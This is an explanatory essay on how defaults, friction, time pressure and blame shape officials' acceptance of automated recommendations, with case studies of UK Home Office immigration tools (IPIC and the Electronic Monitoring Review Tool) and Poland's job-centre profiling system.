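# Choice architecture and time pressure in human review of automated recommendations in public administration

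## What makes accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it

Public agencies decide who receives a benefit, which job seekers get training, whether a migrant stays in detention and whether a defendant is released before trial. In many of these agencies, software now proposes a decision, and an official accepts or rejects it. Such a proposal is an *automated recommendation*, whether the software follows fixed rules or uses a trained model. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers do not follow.

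Agencies keep the official in the process to guard against the software's mistakes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide such oversight into monitoring a system and intervening when something needs correcting. They say that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Lawyers use the related idea of *meaningful human involvement*, which requires a reviewer to have the authority, competence and information to change the outcome, and to use them.

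An official can formally have all of this and still find one answer much harder to give than the other. *Choice architecture* is the way options are presented, ordered and made easy or laborious, which affects what people choose. Its main elements here are defaults and friction. The *default* is the outcome that follows if the official does nothing or takes the easiest step. *Friction* is extra effort attached to an option, such as a required reason, an additional screen or a supervisor's approval. *Time pressure* means having less time than a proper check needs, because of a deadline, a target or the number of cases.

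A recommendation proposes an action, while a *prediction* only estimates what will happen. A score of 7 out of 10 for the risk of missing a court date leaves the judge to decide how much risk is too much. A recommendation to detain, shown on the same screen, includes an answer to that question. In practice, a prediction can also carry an implicit recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, point out that a doctor who sees a high risk score may well read it as advice to order a test.

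### The steps of a review

In a typical review, the software issues a recommendation, a screen displays it, and the official checks the file, decides, records the decision, and may later have to answer for it. Each of these six steps can make rejecting the recommendation harder than accepting it.

A recommendation can become the default before the official has read anything, so that only an official who disagrees has to change something. The interface can make rejecting it harder still by preselecting the accept button or placing the override function two menus away. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a European Data Protection Supervisor briefing that covers rule-based software as well as AI, describes interfaces that lack clear or responsive controls and systems configured to favour the automated result over manual input.

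An official can accept a recommendation without examining the file, because accepting requires only that they find nothing wrong. To reject it, they have to find a specific fact, judge that it outweighs whatever the software relied on, and feel qualified to make that judgement. The EDPS notes that officials often do not feel qualified when a system draws on complex or specialised data. A rejection may also need a second signature when the decision is made. When it is recorded, it may need written reasons, as in the UK Home Office tools that required an explanation only from officials who disagreed.

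Performance targets make it harder for reviewers to spend the extra time that rejecting a recommendation takes. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

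Later scrutiny is the least visible deterrent to rejecting a recommendation, and perhaps the strongest. An official who accepts a recommendation that turns out to be wrong can point to the software, but one who wrongly overrides it bears the blame alone. McLaughlin and Spiess give audits and public backlash as reasons why a decision-maker might fear this blame, and bail judges in Kentucky offer a test of how much it matters. A judge who releases a defendant against advice to detain will hear about it if the defendant commits a crime, but one who detains against advice to release will probably never learn that the defendant was harmless, because nobody observes what a detained person would have done. Cautious recommendations should therefore be harder to reject than permissive ones, even when the screen presents both in the same way.

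Making a recommendation harder to reject than to accept can be legitimate. A tool may be right more often than the officials who use it, and a requirement to give reasons exposes overrides based on whim or prejudice. But the same requirement deters overrides that would have been correct.

### Automation bias and its history

Researchers studied deference to software for decades before most public agencies had software that made recommendations. They call it *automation bias*, which means following an automated output, or failing to act without one, when other available evidence points the other way. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, a caseworker overlooks an obvious forgery because a fraud check raised no alert. In a *commission error*, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the software recommends refusing a claim because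 a document is missing, and the caseworker refuses it even though the document is in the file.

The research began in aviation, where computers were taking over navigation and fault detection. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays. They described automation bias as using automated cues instead of searching vigilantly for information. In one simulated flight, the crew-alert system falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although they had heard beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available and said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose one.

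In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka compared people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty students kept a symbol on target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges never did. The aid did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

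In that experiment, the aid still helped overall despite its errors: over all 100 events, aided students gave about 89 correct responses, against 84 for unaided students. The aided students also underestimated its accuracy, guessing 81% on average when it announced 94% of events correctly. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the task made more errors. In a follow-up with 144 students, neither a second crew member nor an instruction to verify every directive reduced the errors. Teaching people about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

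Mosier and colleagues found that making the professional pilots formally accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who reported feeling personally accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable.

People also fail to follow good advice. *Algorithm aversion* means giving an automated output less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Selective adherence* means following advice more readily when it agrees with one's own beliefs or stereotypes, so the same official can trust advice too much in one case and too little in the next.

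### A rule for when to reject

Deference can also arise without any bias at all. Suppose an official thinks there is a chance q that a recommendation is wrong. Let L_A be the loss to the official from accepting a wrong recommendation and L_R the loss from rejecting a right one, and let c_A and c_R be the effort that accepting and rejecting take. Accepting then has an expected cost of q × L_A + c_A, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × L_R + c_R. Rejecting is the cheaper course when

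q > (L_R + c_R − c_A) / (L_A + L_R).

The rule is an illustration, since reviewers don't do this calculation as they work, but it shows how each kind of burden changes the threshold. The table uses invented numbers and sets the effort of accepting at zero.

| Situation | L_A | L_R | c_R | Reject when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses, no extra effort | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rejecting takes effort | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.70 |
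| Same effort, official has much at stake | 100 | 100 | 4 | 0.52 |
| Same effort, official has little at stake | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| No effort, but extra blame for a failed override | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.67 |

In the second row, an official who is 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong will still accept it. The third and fourth rows show that the same extra effort of rejecting can be trivial or decisive. Once that effort equals L_A, the threshold reaches 1 and the official never gains by rejecting, even when certain of an error. L_A includes only the official's own loss. An applicant who wrongly loses a benefit may suffer enormously, but if none of that harm reaches the official through conscience, complaints or appeals, having to fill in a short form is enough to stop the official from rejecting the recommendation.

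The last row is essentially the model of McLaughlin and Spiess, who add a penalty for mistakes made against the recommendation and derive a threshold of the same form. They prove that a larger penalty makes people follow the recommendation more, and that this worsens decisions because people make less use of what they know and the software does not. In some settings, a recommendation can leave decisions worse than no recommendation would. The damage is greatest in uncertain cases. A reviewer who can be sure of the right answer runs no risk of the penalty and ignores it, but one who finds both answers equally likely will follow the recommendation to avoid the penalty.

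### Time and the cost of finding out

The rule takes q as known. Time pressure works at an earlier point, by making it costly to find out what q is.

Before opening the file, an official knows at most how often the tool errs. If it errs one time in ten, q starts at 0.1, well below any threshold in the table, and accepting is sensible without further information. Only a check can raise q far enough to justify an override. Suppose that a full check catches 80% of errors and never raises a false alarm. With L_A at 10 and no friction, checking saves the official 0.1 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8 units of expected loss per file, so it is worth doing only if the burden of checking is less than that. A deadline makes the minutes spent checking more burdensome. Friction reduces the benefit of checking. If an override takes 4 units of effort, each error found saves only 6 and the value of checking falls to 0.48,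 so an official who expects rejection to be laborious has less reason to check.

Experiments on how people use AI advice broadly support this account. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against its benefit, and that an explanation from the software reduces over-reliance only where it makes checking easier.

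Congestion further discourages checking. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews AI output while other work waits. Every minute spent on one file delays all the files behind it, so the reviewer checks only outputs whose apparent risk exceeds a threshold. That threshold equals the loss from delay divided by the product of the reviewer's skill and the loss from a missed error. In one worked example, risky outputs become more common, which slows the queue, roughly triples the loss from delay, and raises the threshold from 0.11 to 0.33. An output with an apparent 30% chance of error, which would have been checked before, now goes unchecked. The reviewers in this model have no cognitive bias. They check less when risky outputs are more common because each check causes a greater loss from delay.

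Accepting a recommendation is also easier when someone else bears the harm of a missed error. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives the error rate below which checking is not worth the time. If checking for an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and undoing a missed one takes 600, the break-even rate is about 0.85%, and any tool that errs more often deserves checking. For an official who feels only a tenth of the harm, the 600 minutes become 60 and the break-even rate rises to 10%, so that official would rationally accept unchecked output from any tool that errs less often than that.

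These are models, and they provide little evidence of how strongly real officials respond. Researchers have measured the effects of deadlines in laboratory tasks, pathology and air defence. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) makes the same argument about public administration in organisational terms: scarce time, productivity targets and pressure to standardise make routine acceptance a reasonable response to the job.

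### A worked queue, and why override rates are ambiguous

In a hypothetical office, one official receives 120 recommendations in a 480-minute working day, which leaves an average of four minutes for each. A full check takes 12 minutes, 10% of the recommendations are wrong, and a full check catches 80% of the errors. The official therefore has time to fully check 40 files and accepts the other 80 unread. If the official picks the 40 without knowing which are risky, they will contain about 4 of the day's 12 errors, and the checks will catch about 3.2. The official accepts about 97% of recommendations, including 8.8 wrong ones.

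The number of errors caught depends on how the official spends the time. An official who is good at spotting risky files might choose 40 that contain 9 of the 12 errors, and checking them would catch 7.2. Spending four minutes on every file would catch about 5 if the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off, as Bartolucci and Vivo assume, and as Lijo does too. This fails if the official spends those four minutes opening documents. Extra work for rejections reduces the number of errors caught. If each rejection takes another 20 minutes to write up, the official completes only 35 full checks and catches 2.8 errors.

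Suppose a second office has a better tool, wrong in 2.7% of cases, and an official with enough time to check every file perfectly. This official overrides 3.2 of 120 recommendations and so also accepts about 97%. The two offices report the same override rate, but the first lets 8.8 errors through and the second none. A low override rate can therefore result from either good review of a good tool or superficial review of a poor one.

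A high override rate is no more conclusive than a low one. Suppose an official using the tool with the 10% error rate rejects 12 files a day at random. The override rate then matches the tool's error rate, which looks reassuring, but on average only 1.2 of those rejections are correct. The other 10.8 turn correct recommendations into wrong decisions, leaving 21.6 errors a day, compared with 12 if the official had accepted everything. For this reason, *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) pairs the override rate with *override accuracy*, the share of overrides that were correct. The two measures still don't show how many errors officials missed.

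Recommendations can make people readier to say yes without changing their overall accuracy, so accuracy figures can miss the effect. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a problem of signal detection, a theory that separates how well people tell two cases apart from how much evidence they want before saying yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applied the theory to 290 people who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, others got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation, and others had no help. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but those who saw recommendations said yes on less evidence than those without help. Those who only explored the evidence needed about as much as those without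 help. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, and the unaided ones were very reluctant to say yes, so the shift took people towards a neutral standard. In a benefit-fraud unit, where "yes" is an accusation, even a small shift towards saying yes would matter.

Agencies can collect better evidence than a log of accepts and rejects, which cannot show whether an approval was real or a rubber stamp. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI systems that do research. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) proposes also recording the time spent on each review and the reasons given, and reviewing cases qualitatively. Review time is informative in the invented offices because one opens 40 files and the other 120, although opening a file doesn't prove that anyone read it.

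Accepted recommendations, which most audits skip, provide the most direct evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements, which would also stop overrides from being the only decisions scrutinised. The sample need not be large. If auditors who recognise every error re-examined 30 accepted files from each office, they would have a more than 90% chance of finding at least one wrong decision in the first office and would find none in the second.

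## The UK Home Office tools: reasons required only for rejection

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend enforcement action against people who may have no right to stay in the country. Caseworkers can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, but to reject one they must choose a reason from a menu and update other records.

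These details come from training manuals that the Home Office released in redacted form in October 2024, a year after the campaign group Privacy International asked for them. In August 2025 the group complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, examines the manuals in detail and gives page references for its descriptions of screens and instructions. Its claims about how caseworkers respond are inferences, since training manuals don't record decisions.

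### How a case reaches a caseworker

IPIC applies fixed rules and does not learn from past cases. Each rule picks out people who meet certain conditions and suggests an action to consider for them. The Home Office piloted three sets of rules in 2016 and has added others since 2019. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, lists IPIC among the systems that the government is trialling or using in immigration.

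The manuals cover six kinds of work. Some of their rules are used to prepare removals from the UK or to deal with EU citizens whose applications to stay after Brexit failed. Others select people who could report to the authorities digitally while on immigration bail, people who are due for some action when they report in person, or people who have absconded. The rest select people whose details the Home Office will pass to other public bodies, such as the National Health Service, which may then charge them for treatment.

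Accepting a recommendation can have serious consequences. The Home Office told the borders inspectorate that IPIC can recommend detaining people when they report in person. It denies using the tool to decide applications to stay, removal directions, bail or bail conditions, and Privacy International accepts that this is strictly correct. Digital reporting, for example, is a way of meeting a bail condition, not a condition itself. The group objects that a recommendation for an enforcement step still leads towards detention or removal.

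Before a caseworker sees any recommendation, someone with "manager" access (a permission level, not a job grade) sets up a work group for one type of action and assigns caseworkers to it. Under some rule sets, users can filter the recommendations by age or nationality. The Home Office's equality assessment describes using filters to find people for charter flights. For removals, a "get next" function also fixes the order in which cases appear.

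Someone else has already chosen the action and the pool of people, so the caseworker starts with the narrow question of whether this action suits this person. A caseworker with an open file might instead ask what, if anything, should happen next. This narrowing is also a form of choice architecture, and it would remain even if accepting and rejecting took the same effort.

The screen described in the removals manual has tabs for the person's details, documents, reporting status, barriers to removal, harm, family status and vulnerability. The first tab contains the name, date of birth, nationality, gender and reference numbers. The Home Office also tells removals caseworkers to consult its main case databases before deciding whether IPIC has recommended the right person.

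### Accepting, rejecting and holding

Under every rule set, a caseworker can accept a recommendation without explanation. To reject a removals recommendation, the caseworker answers the question "why do you want to reject this case" from a drop-down menu. The Home Office has redacted all the options except "reason not listed". The caseworker can also explain further in an optional box. The caseworker must then update the other case systems, so that IPIC does not recommend the same person for the same action again.

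Most rule sets also let a caseworker put a recommendation on hold, again by choosing a reason from a menu. One option is to refer the case to a manager. The Home Office describes a hold in removals cases as temporary, so a caseworker who has doubts must still decide eventually.

The manuals require a reason only for disagreement or delay. They are less clear about which choice takes more work overall. Selecting "reason not listed" and leaving the box empty takes seconds. Updating the databases takes longer, but accepting also creates work. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on what the Home Office had to disclose, the department explained that an accepted action does not happen until staff enter it in the core casework systems. The digital reporting manual also says that a user who accepts must still set the person up for digital reporting, which could easily take longer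 than correcting a database entry.

Even so, the two kinds of work may feel different to the person doing them, because work after an acceptance moves a case forward, which is what an enforcement unit exists to do, while work after a rejection only records that nothing will happen. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024) assumes that rejection takes more work. Timing both paths from the first click to the last database entry would test this.

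Correcting records can also be harder than a manual suggests, and an official who spots an error may be unable to get it fixed. In November 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over Helios, a separate border system that launched in October 2024. According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), Helios users could not amend wrong records themselves and had no dedicated way to report them. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team that could no longer make the changes. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported errors at all because they did not know how. The case is not evidence about IPIC.

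The instructions for reviewing a recommendation vary widely. The table follows Privacy International's reading of the manuals.

| Rule set | What caseworkers should check before deciding | Time to change an acceptance | Time to change a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals | IPIC and the case databases | 5 days | 20 days |
| Failed EU Settlement Scheme applications | No instruction | Until the next weekly batch | Until the next weekly batch |
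| Digital reporting | Personal details, and whether the recommendation is appropriate | 5 days | 20 days |
| Reporting in person | No instruction | 5 days | 20 days |
| Tracing absconders | IPIC and the case databases | 5 days | 20 days |
| Sharing details with other bodies | IPIC and the case databases, after reading guidance notes | Unclear | Unclear |

For failed EU Settlement Scheme applications, the Home Office tells caseworkers to review the data before they change a decision. A caseworker who followed the manual exactly could accept a recommendation without looking anything up, but would have to consult the databases to reverse that acceptance. Caseworkers may well check more than the manual requires. This difference matters most for a new or hurried caseworker, who has little besides the manual to rely on.

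### Five days to change an acceptance, twenty to change a rejection

Under four of the rule sets, a caseworker has 5 days to change an accepted recommendation and 20 days to change a rejected one. Privacy International lists this difference among the features that push officials towards accepting. On this reading, an acceptance is nearly final, while a rejection stays open to change. Caseworkers also have less time to correct the error when they wrongly accept a recommendation to take enforcement action against someone.

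The difference may instead arise because an accepted case has to move on to the next step, and a 20-day window would delay every action by almost three weeks. No later step depends on a rejected case, so it can stay open with little disruption.

The longer window could even make rejecting easier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the caseworker counts either kind of mistake as 10 units of harm and the extra effort of rejecting as 2. The caseworker should reject only when more than 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If the chance to undo a mistaken rejection halves its expected harm, the threshold falls to about 47%. The window helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

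Counts of changed decisions would help to choose between these readings. If caseworkers or managers often turn rejections into acceptances between day 6 and day 20, the longer window increases enforcement, whatever its purpose. If almost nobody changes a decision after the first few days, the difference between the windows hardly matters. The instructions slightly support Privacy International's view. In the digital reporting manual, the Home Office allows changes to an accepted recommendation only where someone has made a mistake, but sets no such limit for rejected ones.

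### What rejection reasons can reveal

The Home Office explains in its removals manual that reasons for rejection help to identify problems in the rules or the data, which is a sensible purpose. If many caseworkers reject recommendations because the person has a pending asylum claim, for instance, the rule may be missing a condition. Asking for a reason with every acceptance would produce a lot of text and probably little information.

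But rejection reasons reveal only the errors that caseworkers catch. If a rule wrongly selects 100 people and caseworkers reject 20 of them, the team that maintains the rules learns about 20 errors at most. The other 80 are recorded as successful recommendations. When a caseworker chooses the catch-all option, "reason not listed", and gives no explanation, the team learns only that something was wrong. Making the explanation compulsory would help the team, but rejecting a recommendation would then take more effort.

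In a different instruction, on sharing people's details with other public bodies, the Home Office tells managers to alert the rules team if caseworkers reject "too many" cases. Privacy International could not find a threshold. A high rejection rate is a reasonable sign of a faulty rule, and an alert may lead to a better one. Privacy International's account of the manual mentions no corresponding alert for a very high acceptance rate, which can be a sign of careless review.

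The same rule set has the strongest safeguard in the manuals. After caseworkers finish their cases, a manager re-examines a sample of both acceptances and rejections and can reverse either. This can find errors in accepted recommendations, for which caseworkers need not give reasons. The borders inspectorate reported in 2021 that staff sampled 100 cases a month to check that the rules were working, and checked matched cases by hand before other departments considered a sanction. The Home Office had suspended these sanctions for three months in 2018 after the Windrush scandal, in which it treated long-settled Commonwealth migrants as illegal immigrants.

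The Home Office also evaluated the pilot internally. In 2022 it gave the Public Law Project, a legal charity, a redacted copy of the evaluation's executive summary and background section. A before-and-after comparison of acceptance rates would be a natural part of such an evaluation, but a rise could reflect either better recommendations or less careful review.

### Do the screens lead caseworkers to accept?

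Privacy International asks what would stop officials from rubber-stamping recommendations under "punishing targets and casework backlogs". The Home Office replied to similar concerns in the freedom of information dispute. The ICO quotes the department as saying that staff consider every recommendation, that it encourages them to reject inappropriate ones, and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". The department also says the tool saves staff from searching for the next case, leaving them more time for casework.

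Caseworkers could still accept recommendations too readily even if all these statements are true. A unit with no target for acceptances may still have one for the number of reviews. Privacy International gives no evidence of such a target or of how long reviews take. The closest instruction in the manuals is for managers to check often that their groups have enough cases to review, which is ordinary management and not a deadline.

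The most useful evidence would be acceptance and rejection rates for each rule set and an independent check of accepted cases. The Home Office could easily calculate the rates, because IPIC produces reports on activity over periods of up to six months and keeps each recommendation for at least five years. Without this evidence, the argument that IPIC causes over-acceptance rests on the tool's design and on research about other tools.

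### The Electronic Monitoring Review Tool

A second Home Office tool narrowed the choice more severely. People on immigration bail who face deportation must wear or carry a GPS tracker, unless tracking would be impractical or would breach their human rights. Some wear an ankle tag, while others carry a handheld device that tracks them around the clock and requires them to scan their fingerprints several times a day. The Home Office reviews each case every three months, and in November 2022 it began using the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool (EMRT) in those reviews. It described the tool as a stopgap until IPIC could do the same job.

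A caseworker first gathered information on missed charging, tampering, health, offences and barriers to removal. When the caseworker entered the person's reference number, the tool filled in the person's name, sentence and a "harm score" of up to 600, based on the offence. The score placed the person in one of five tiers, each with an indicative minimum time on each device. The second-highest tier, which typically went with a six-year sentence, had minimums of 12 months on an ankle tag and 30 months on a handheld device.

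The form then asked about vulnerabilities, such as pregnancy, psychological trauma or being a victim of trafficking. If the caseworker found enough evidence to justify a change of device, a senior official had to authorise the request, and the tool went straight to its recommendation. Otherwise the caseworker entered breaches of bail conditions. The tool compared missed charging and missed reporting with unpublished thresholds that varied by tier. Losing contact for more than seven days without a good explanation counted as non-compliance in every tier. The form ended with questions about imminent removal and other serious risks.

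The tool recommended either keeping the ankle tag ("red") or moving to a handheld device ("green"). It could not recommend ending monitoring, although the Home Office told caseworkers to consider whether monitoring was still needed, and its bail policy mentions "no device" as a possible recommendation. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists three review forms, none of them for ending monitoring: one for keeping the ankle tag, one for people already on a handheld device, and one for people suitable to move to a handheld device.

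The tool also supplied the reasoning. For a move to a handheld device, the caseworker's standard text included the words "I have decided it is proportionate" and referred to the person's offending history. A caseworker who thought monitoring should end had no recommendation to accept, no form in the released set and no standard wording, so they had to propose, justify and write up that option themselves.

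An authorising officer had to approve every move to a handheld device and could send the case back. To keep someone on an ankle tag, a caseworker filed the form and set a date for the next review, possibly with some feedback later. Accepting the tool's green recommendation therefore took more effort than accepting a red one. IPIC requires extra work when officials disagree with the software, whereas these approval rules required it for the more lenient outcome, even when the software recommended it.

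The harm score left caseworkers even less room for judgement. They had to confirm that the minimum period had passed before moving someone off an ankle tag, but Privacy International found no step at which they could dispute the score. The group therefore argues that the score was itself an automated decision, a claim that depends on the legal test of meaningful human involvement. Caseworkers can catch a wrong score only if they have been told how the tool calculates it, and neither the bail policy nor the released training material explains this.

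### Why so few reviews ended monitoring

Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews, and it says it used the tool in all of them. It ended monitoring in 0.9%, or about 16 cases. Privacy International takes this low rate as a sign of defective human oversight.

The figure does not isolate the tool's effect. The law requires monitoring for this group unless an exception applies, so careful reviewers might rarely have ended it even without the tool. The figure may also leave out people with strong arguments for removing a tracker. When someone's lawyers challenge monitoring, a separate legal team reviews the case without the tool, and the quarterly figures do not include those decisions.

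The figure is also not an override rate, because it leaves out every case in which a caseworker rejected a red recommendation in favour of a handheld device, or a green one in favour of the ankle tag. A caseworker could have disagreed with the tool in hundreds of cases without ending monitoring in any of them.

The roughly 16 cases in which monitoring ended count against the strongest version of Privacy International's argument, that caseworkers using the tool had no practical way to end it. The tool could not recommend ending monitoring, so someone must have decided to do so independently of its recommendation. Such decisions were rare, perhaps partly because the tool did not offer that option.

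Comparing periods would be more informative. The Home Office did quarterly reviews under the same legal duty before November 2022 and, by its own account, did them by hand again after August 2023. If it also ended monitoring in 1% of cases in those periods, the tool probably made little difference to that outcome. If the rate was 5%, the missing option would be a leading explanation, though changes in policy or in the mix of cases could also explain the gap.

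### Whether the Home Office stopped using the tool

In April 2024 the Home Office told the law firm Duncan Lewis that it was not using a decision support tool and that staff were doing reviews manually. In September 2024 it told Privacy International that it had discontinued the EMRT in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that the tool improved efficiency. It said it had not replaced the tool.

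Privacy International disputes this. In a letter of 20 May 2024 to another firm, Wilson Solicitors, the Home Office said that during a scheduled review of a client's monitoring, staff had entered details of the case into a "support tool" that uses automated rules. The January 2025 bail policy still says that decision-makers may have access to such a tool.

Neither document proves that use continued. The date of the client's review is redacted, so the letter may describe a review from before August 2023. Policy documents often keep passages about systems that are no longer in use, and "may have access" does not show that anyone does. The unredacted date would do much to resolve the dispute. The ICO can probably establish it, since it has a confidential copy of the letter and can ask the Home Office for the original.

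In explaining why it stopped, the Home Office judged the tool by whether it saved time. It reported no findings in its reply about whether the recommendations were right or whether caseworkers had reviewed them properly.

### The complaint to the regulator

In its complaint of 18 August 2025, which covers both tools, Privacy International argues that human review may be so weak that some decisions count as solely automated. It also raises problems with transparency, data retention and risk assessment. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the group wants an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from processing personal data with the tools. The headline describes an investigation, but the article quotes no confirmation from the ICO.

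The ICO appears to have published no decision on the complaint by early December 2026, more than 15 months after receiving it. An earlier case, on the GPS tagging of migrants, took about 19 months. The ICO began discussing the tagging with the Home Office in August 2022, after Privacy International raised concerns, and announced an enforcement notice and a warning in March 2024 (ICO, 2024). But critics accuse the regulator of neglecting complaints in general, and Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports a threat of legal action over thousands that it has allegedly ignored.

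The ICO's ruling of November 2024 favoured the Home Office but did not resolve the complaint. It concerned whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret under freedom of information law, and the regulator treated possible breaches of data protection law as largely irrelevant to that question. The regulator accepted that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and uses no profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of people's characteristics. But according to the Home Office's own data protection assessment, which Privacy International cites, IPIC does involve profiling that could have legal or similarly significant effects on people.

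The law has also changed since the group filed its complaint, which relies on the old Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation. Draft ICO guidance, on which the US privacy organisation EPIC (2026) commented in June, covers the new provisions on automated decisions, Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO may therefore have to judge past use of the tools under the old rules and any continuing use under the new ones.

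## Poland's job centres: little time and few overrides

The Home Office has not published how often caseworkers reject IPIC's recommendations, but Poland's labour ministry counted overrides of a similar tool. From May 2014 to June 2019, software in the country's roughly 340 job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Counsellors could change the result, but early figures show they did so in only about one case in 170.

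### The interview and the score

Before 2014, counsellors chose whom to help from broad groups defined in law, such as the long-term unemployed and single parents. Critics said this was opaque, varied by area and favoured people who were easy to place in work. The ministry presented the new procedure, which it called profiling, as a way to standardise these choices.

The software used 24 questions. It took the answers to eight from registration data, such as age, sex, education and time out of work. A counsellor asked the other 16 in an interview and chose from preset answers on the screen. The questions sounded open-ended, and the ministry advised counsellors to hide the options so that interviewees could not manipulate the result. For example, when a counsellor asked what made it hard to find work, the person answered freely and the counsellor matched the reply to a list of 22 obstacles.

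The ministry kept the scoring secret until a leak and a court case revealed it. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020) describes how it worked. Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant a person was supposedly less employable. Being a woman added 1 point. Registering mainly to get health insurance added 4, and so did saying that one would not have registered if already insured. Expecting the job centre to find the work added 7. These last three answers used up 15 of the 22 points allowed in the first profile.

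| Profile | Total points | Help the job centre could offer |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 22 | Mainly job offers, with training or start-up money in justified cases |
| II | Over 22 and up to 59 | The full range, including training, apprenticeships, subsidised jobs and start-up money |
| III | Over 59, to a maximum of 155 | Two optional programmes and outsourced services, which few offices provided |

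According to AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland*, 2% to 5% of people fell into the first profile, about two-thirds into the second and around 30% into the third. In practice, the third profile excluded people from most help, though they kept free health insurance without having to look for work.

The profile was an automated recommendation, but it was not based on a tested prediction. Civil servants wrote most of the questionnaire, and a statistician later revised it slightly. In 2025, Mazur compared the algorithm with the law and found discrepancies that reflected political decisions. In 2013, for example, the ministry used pilot data to adjust the formula so that about 60% of people would be assigned to the second profile and 20% to each of the others. Since the score did not estimate anyone's chance of finding work, nobody could calculate how often it was wrong, or how often counsellors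 should have overridden it.

### What a change required

A counsellor could accept the profile without explanation but had to type a justification to change it. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes, which the ministry could see. The ministry's handbook told counsellors that they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This advice presents overrides more as protection against dishonest clients than against a faulty tool.

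*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) reports an override rate of 0.58% of all profilings, citing a letter that the ministry sent to job-centre directors in 2015. The paper does not give the period, but a letter from that year can cover at most the first 19 months of profiling. AlgorithmWatch's "just under 1 in 100", which it attributes to early statistics, is probably a less precise version of the same figure. Later research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska puts corrections below 4%, so the rate may have risen.

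The same letter reported that 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one profile. In 2014 counsellors had an average of 234 unemployed people each. If each counsellor profiled that many people once, a rate of 0.58% comes to about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or just under three per counsellor who made any. About half of the counsellors therefore knew how to override the tool and had been willing to, but they rarely did.

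### Time, supervisors and caseloads

AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason for the low override rate. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. Counsellors at one short-staffed office reported spending about seven minutes per interview and seeing 60 to 70 people a day, which fills seven or eight hours without a break. The workload was heaviest at the start, when offices had to profile everyone already registered as well as new registrants. But in 2015, 69% of interviews still took four minutes or less. At that pace, typing a justification could take up much of the next person's time, and the counsellor had little information for challenging the result beyond the answers just entered.

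The second reason AlgorithmWatch gives is fear of how supervisors would react if someone later questioned the decision. The typed justification and the ministry's access to it made such questions more likely.

Counsellors also benefited from leaving people in the third profile. At one office they met these clients as rarely as twice a year, compared with up to once a week for people in the second profile. One counsellor called not having to take care of them "a big plus" because it left time for people who could be helped. Job centres with better placement rates received extra money, which they could pay out as staff bonuses. Moving a person up from the third profile would have meant more meetings for the counsellor and possibly a lower placement rate for the office. If a person was wrongly placed in the third profile, the harm fell almost entirely on them.

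### Can context explain what bias does not?

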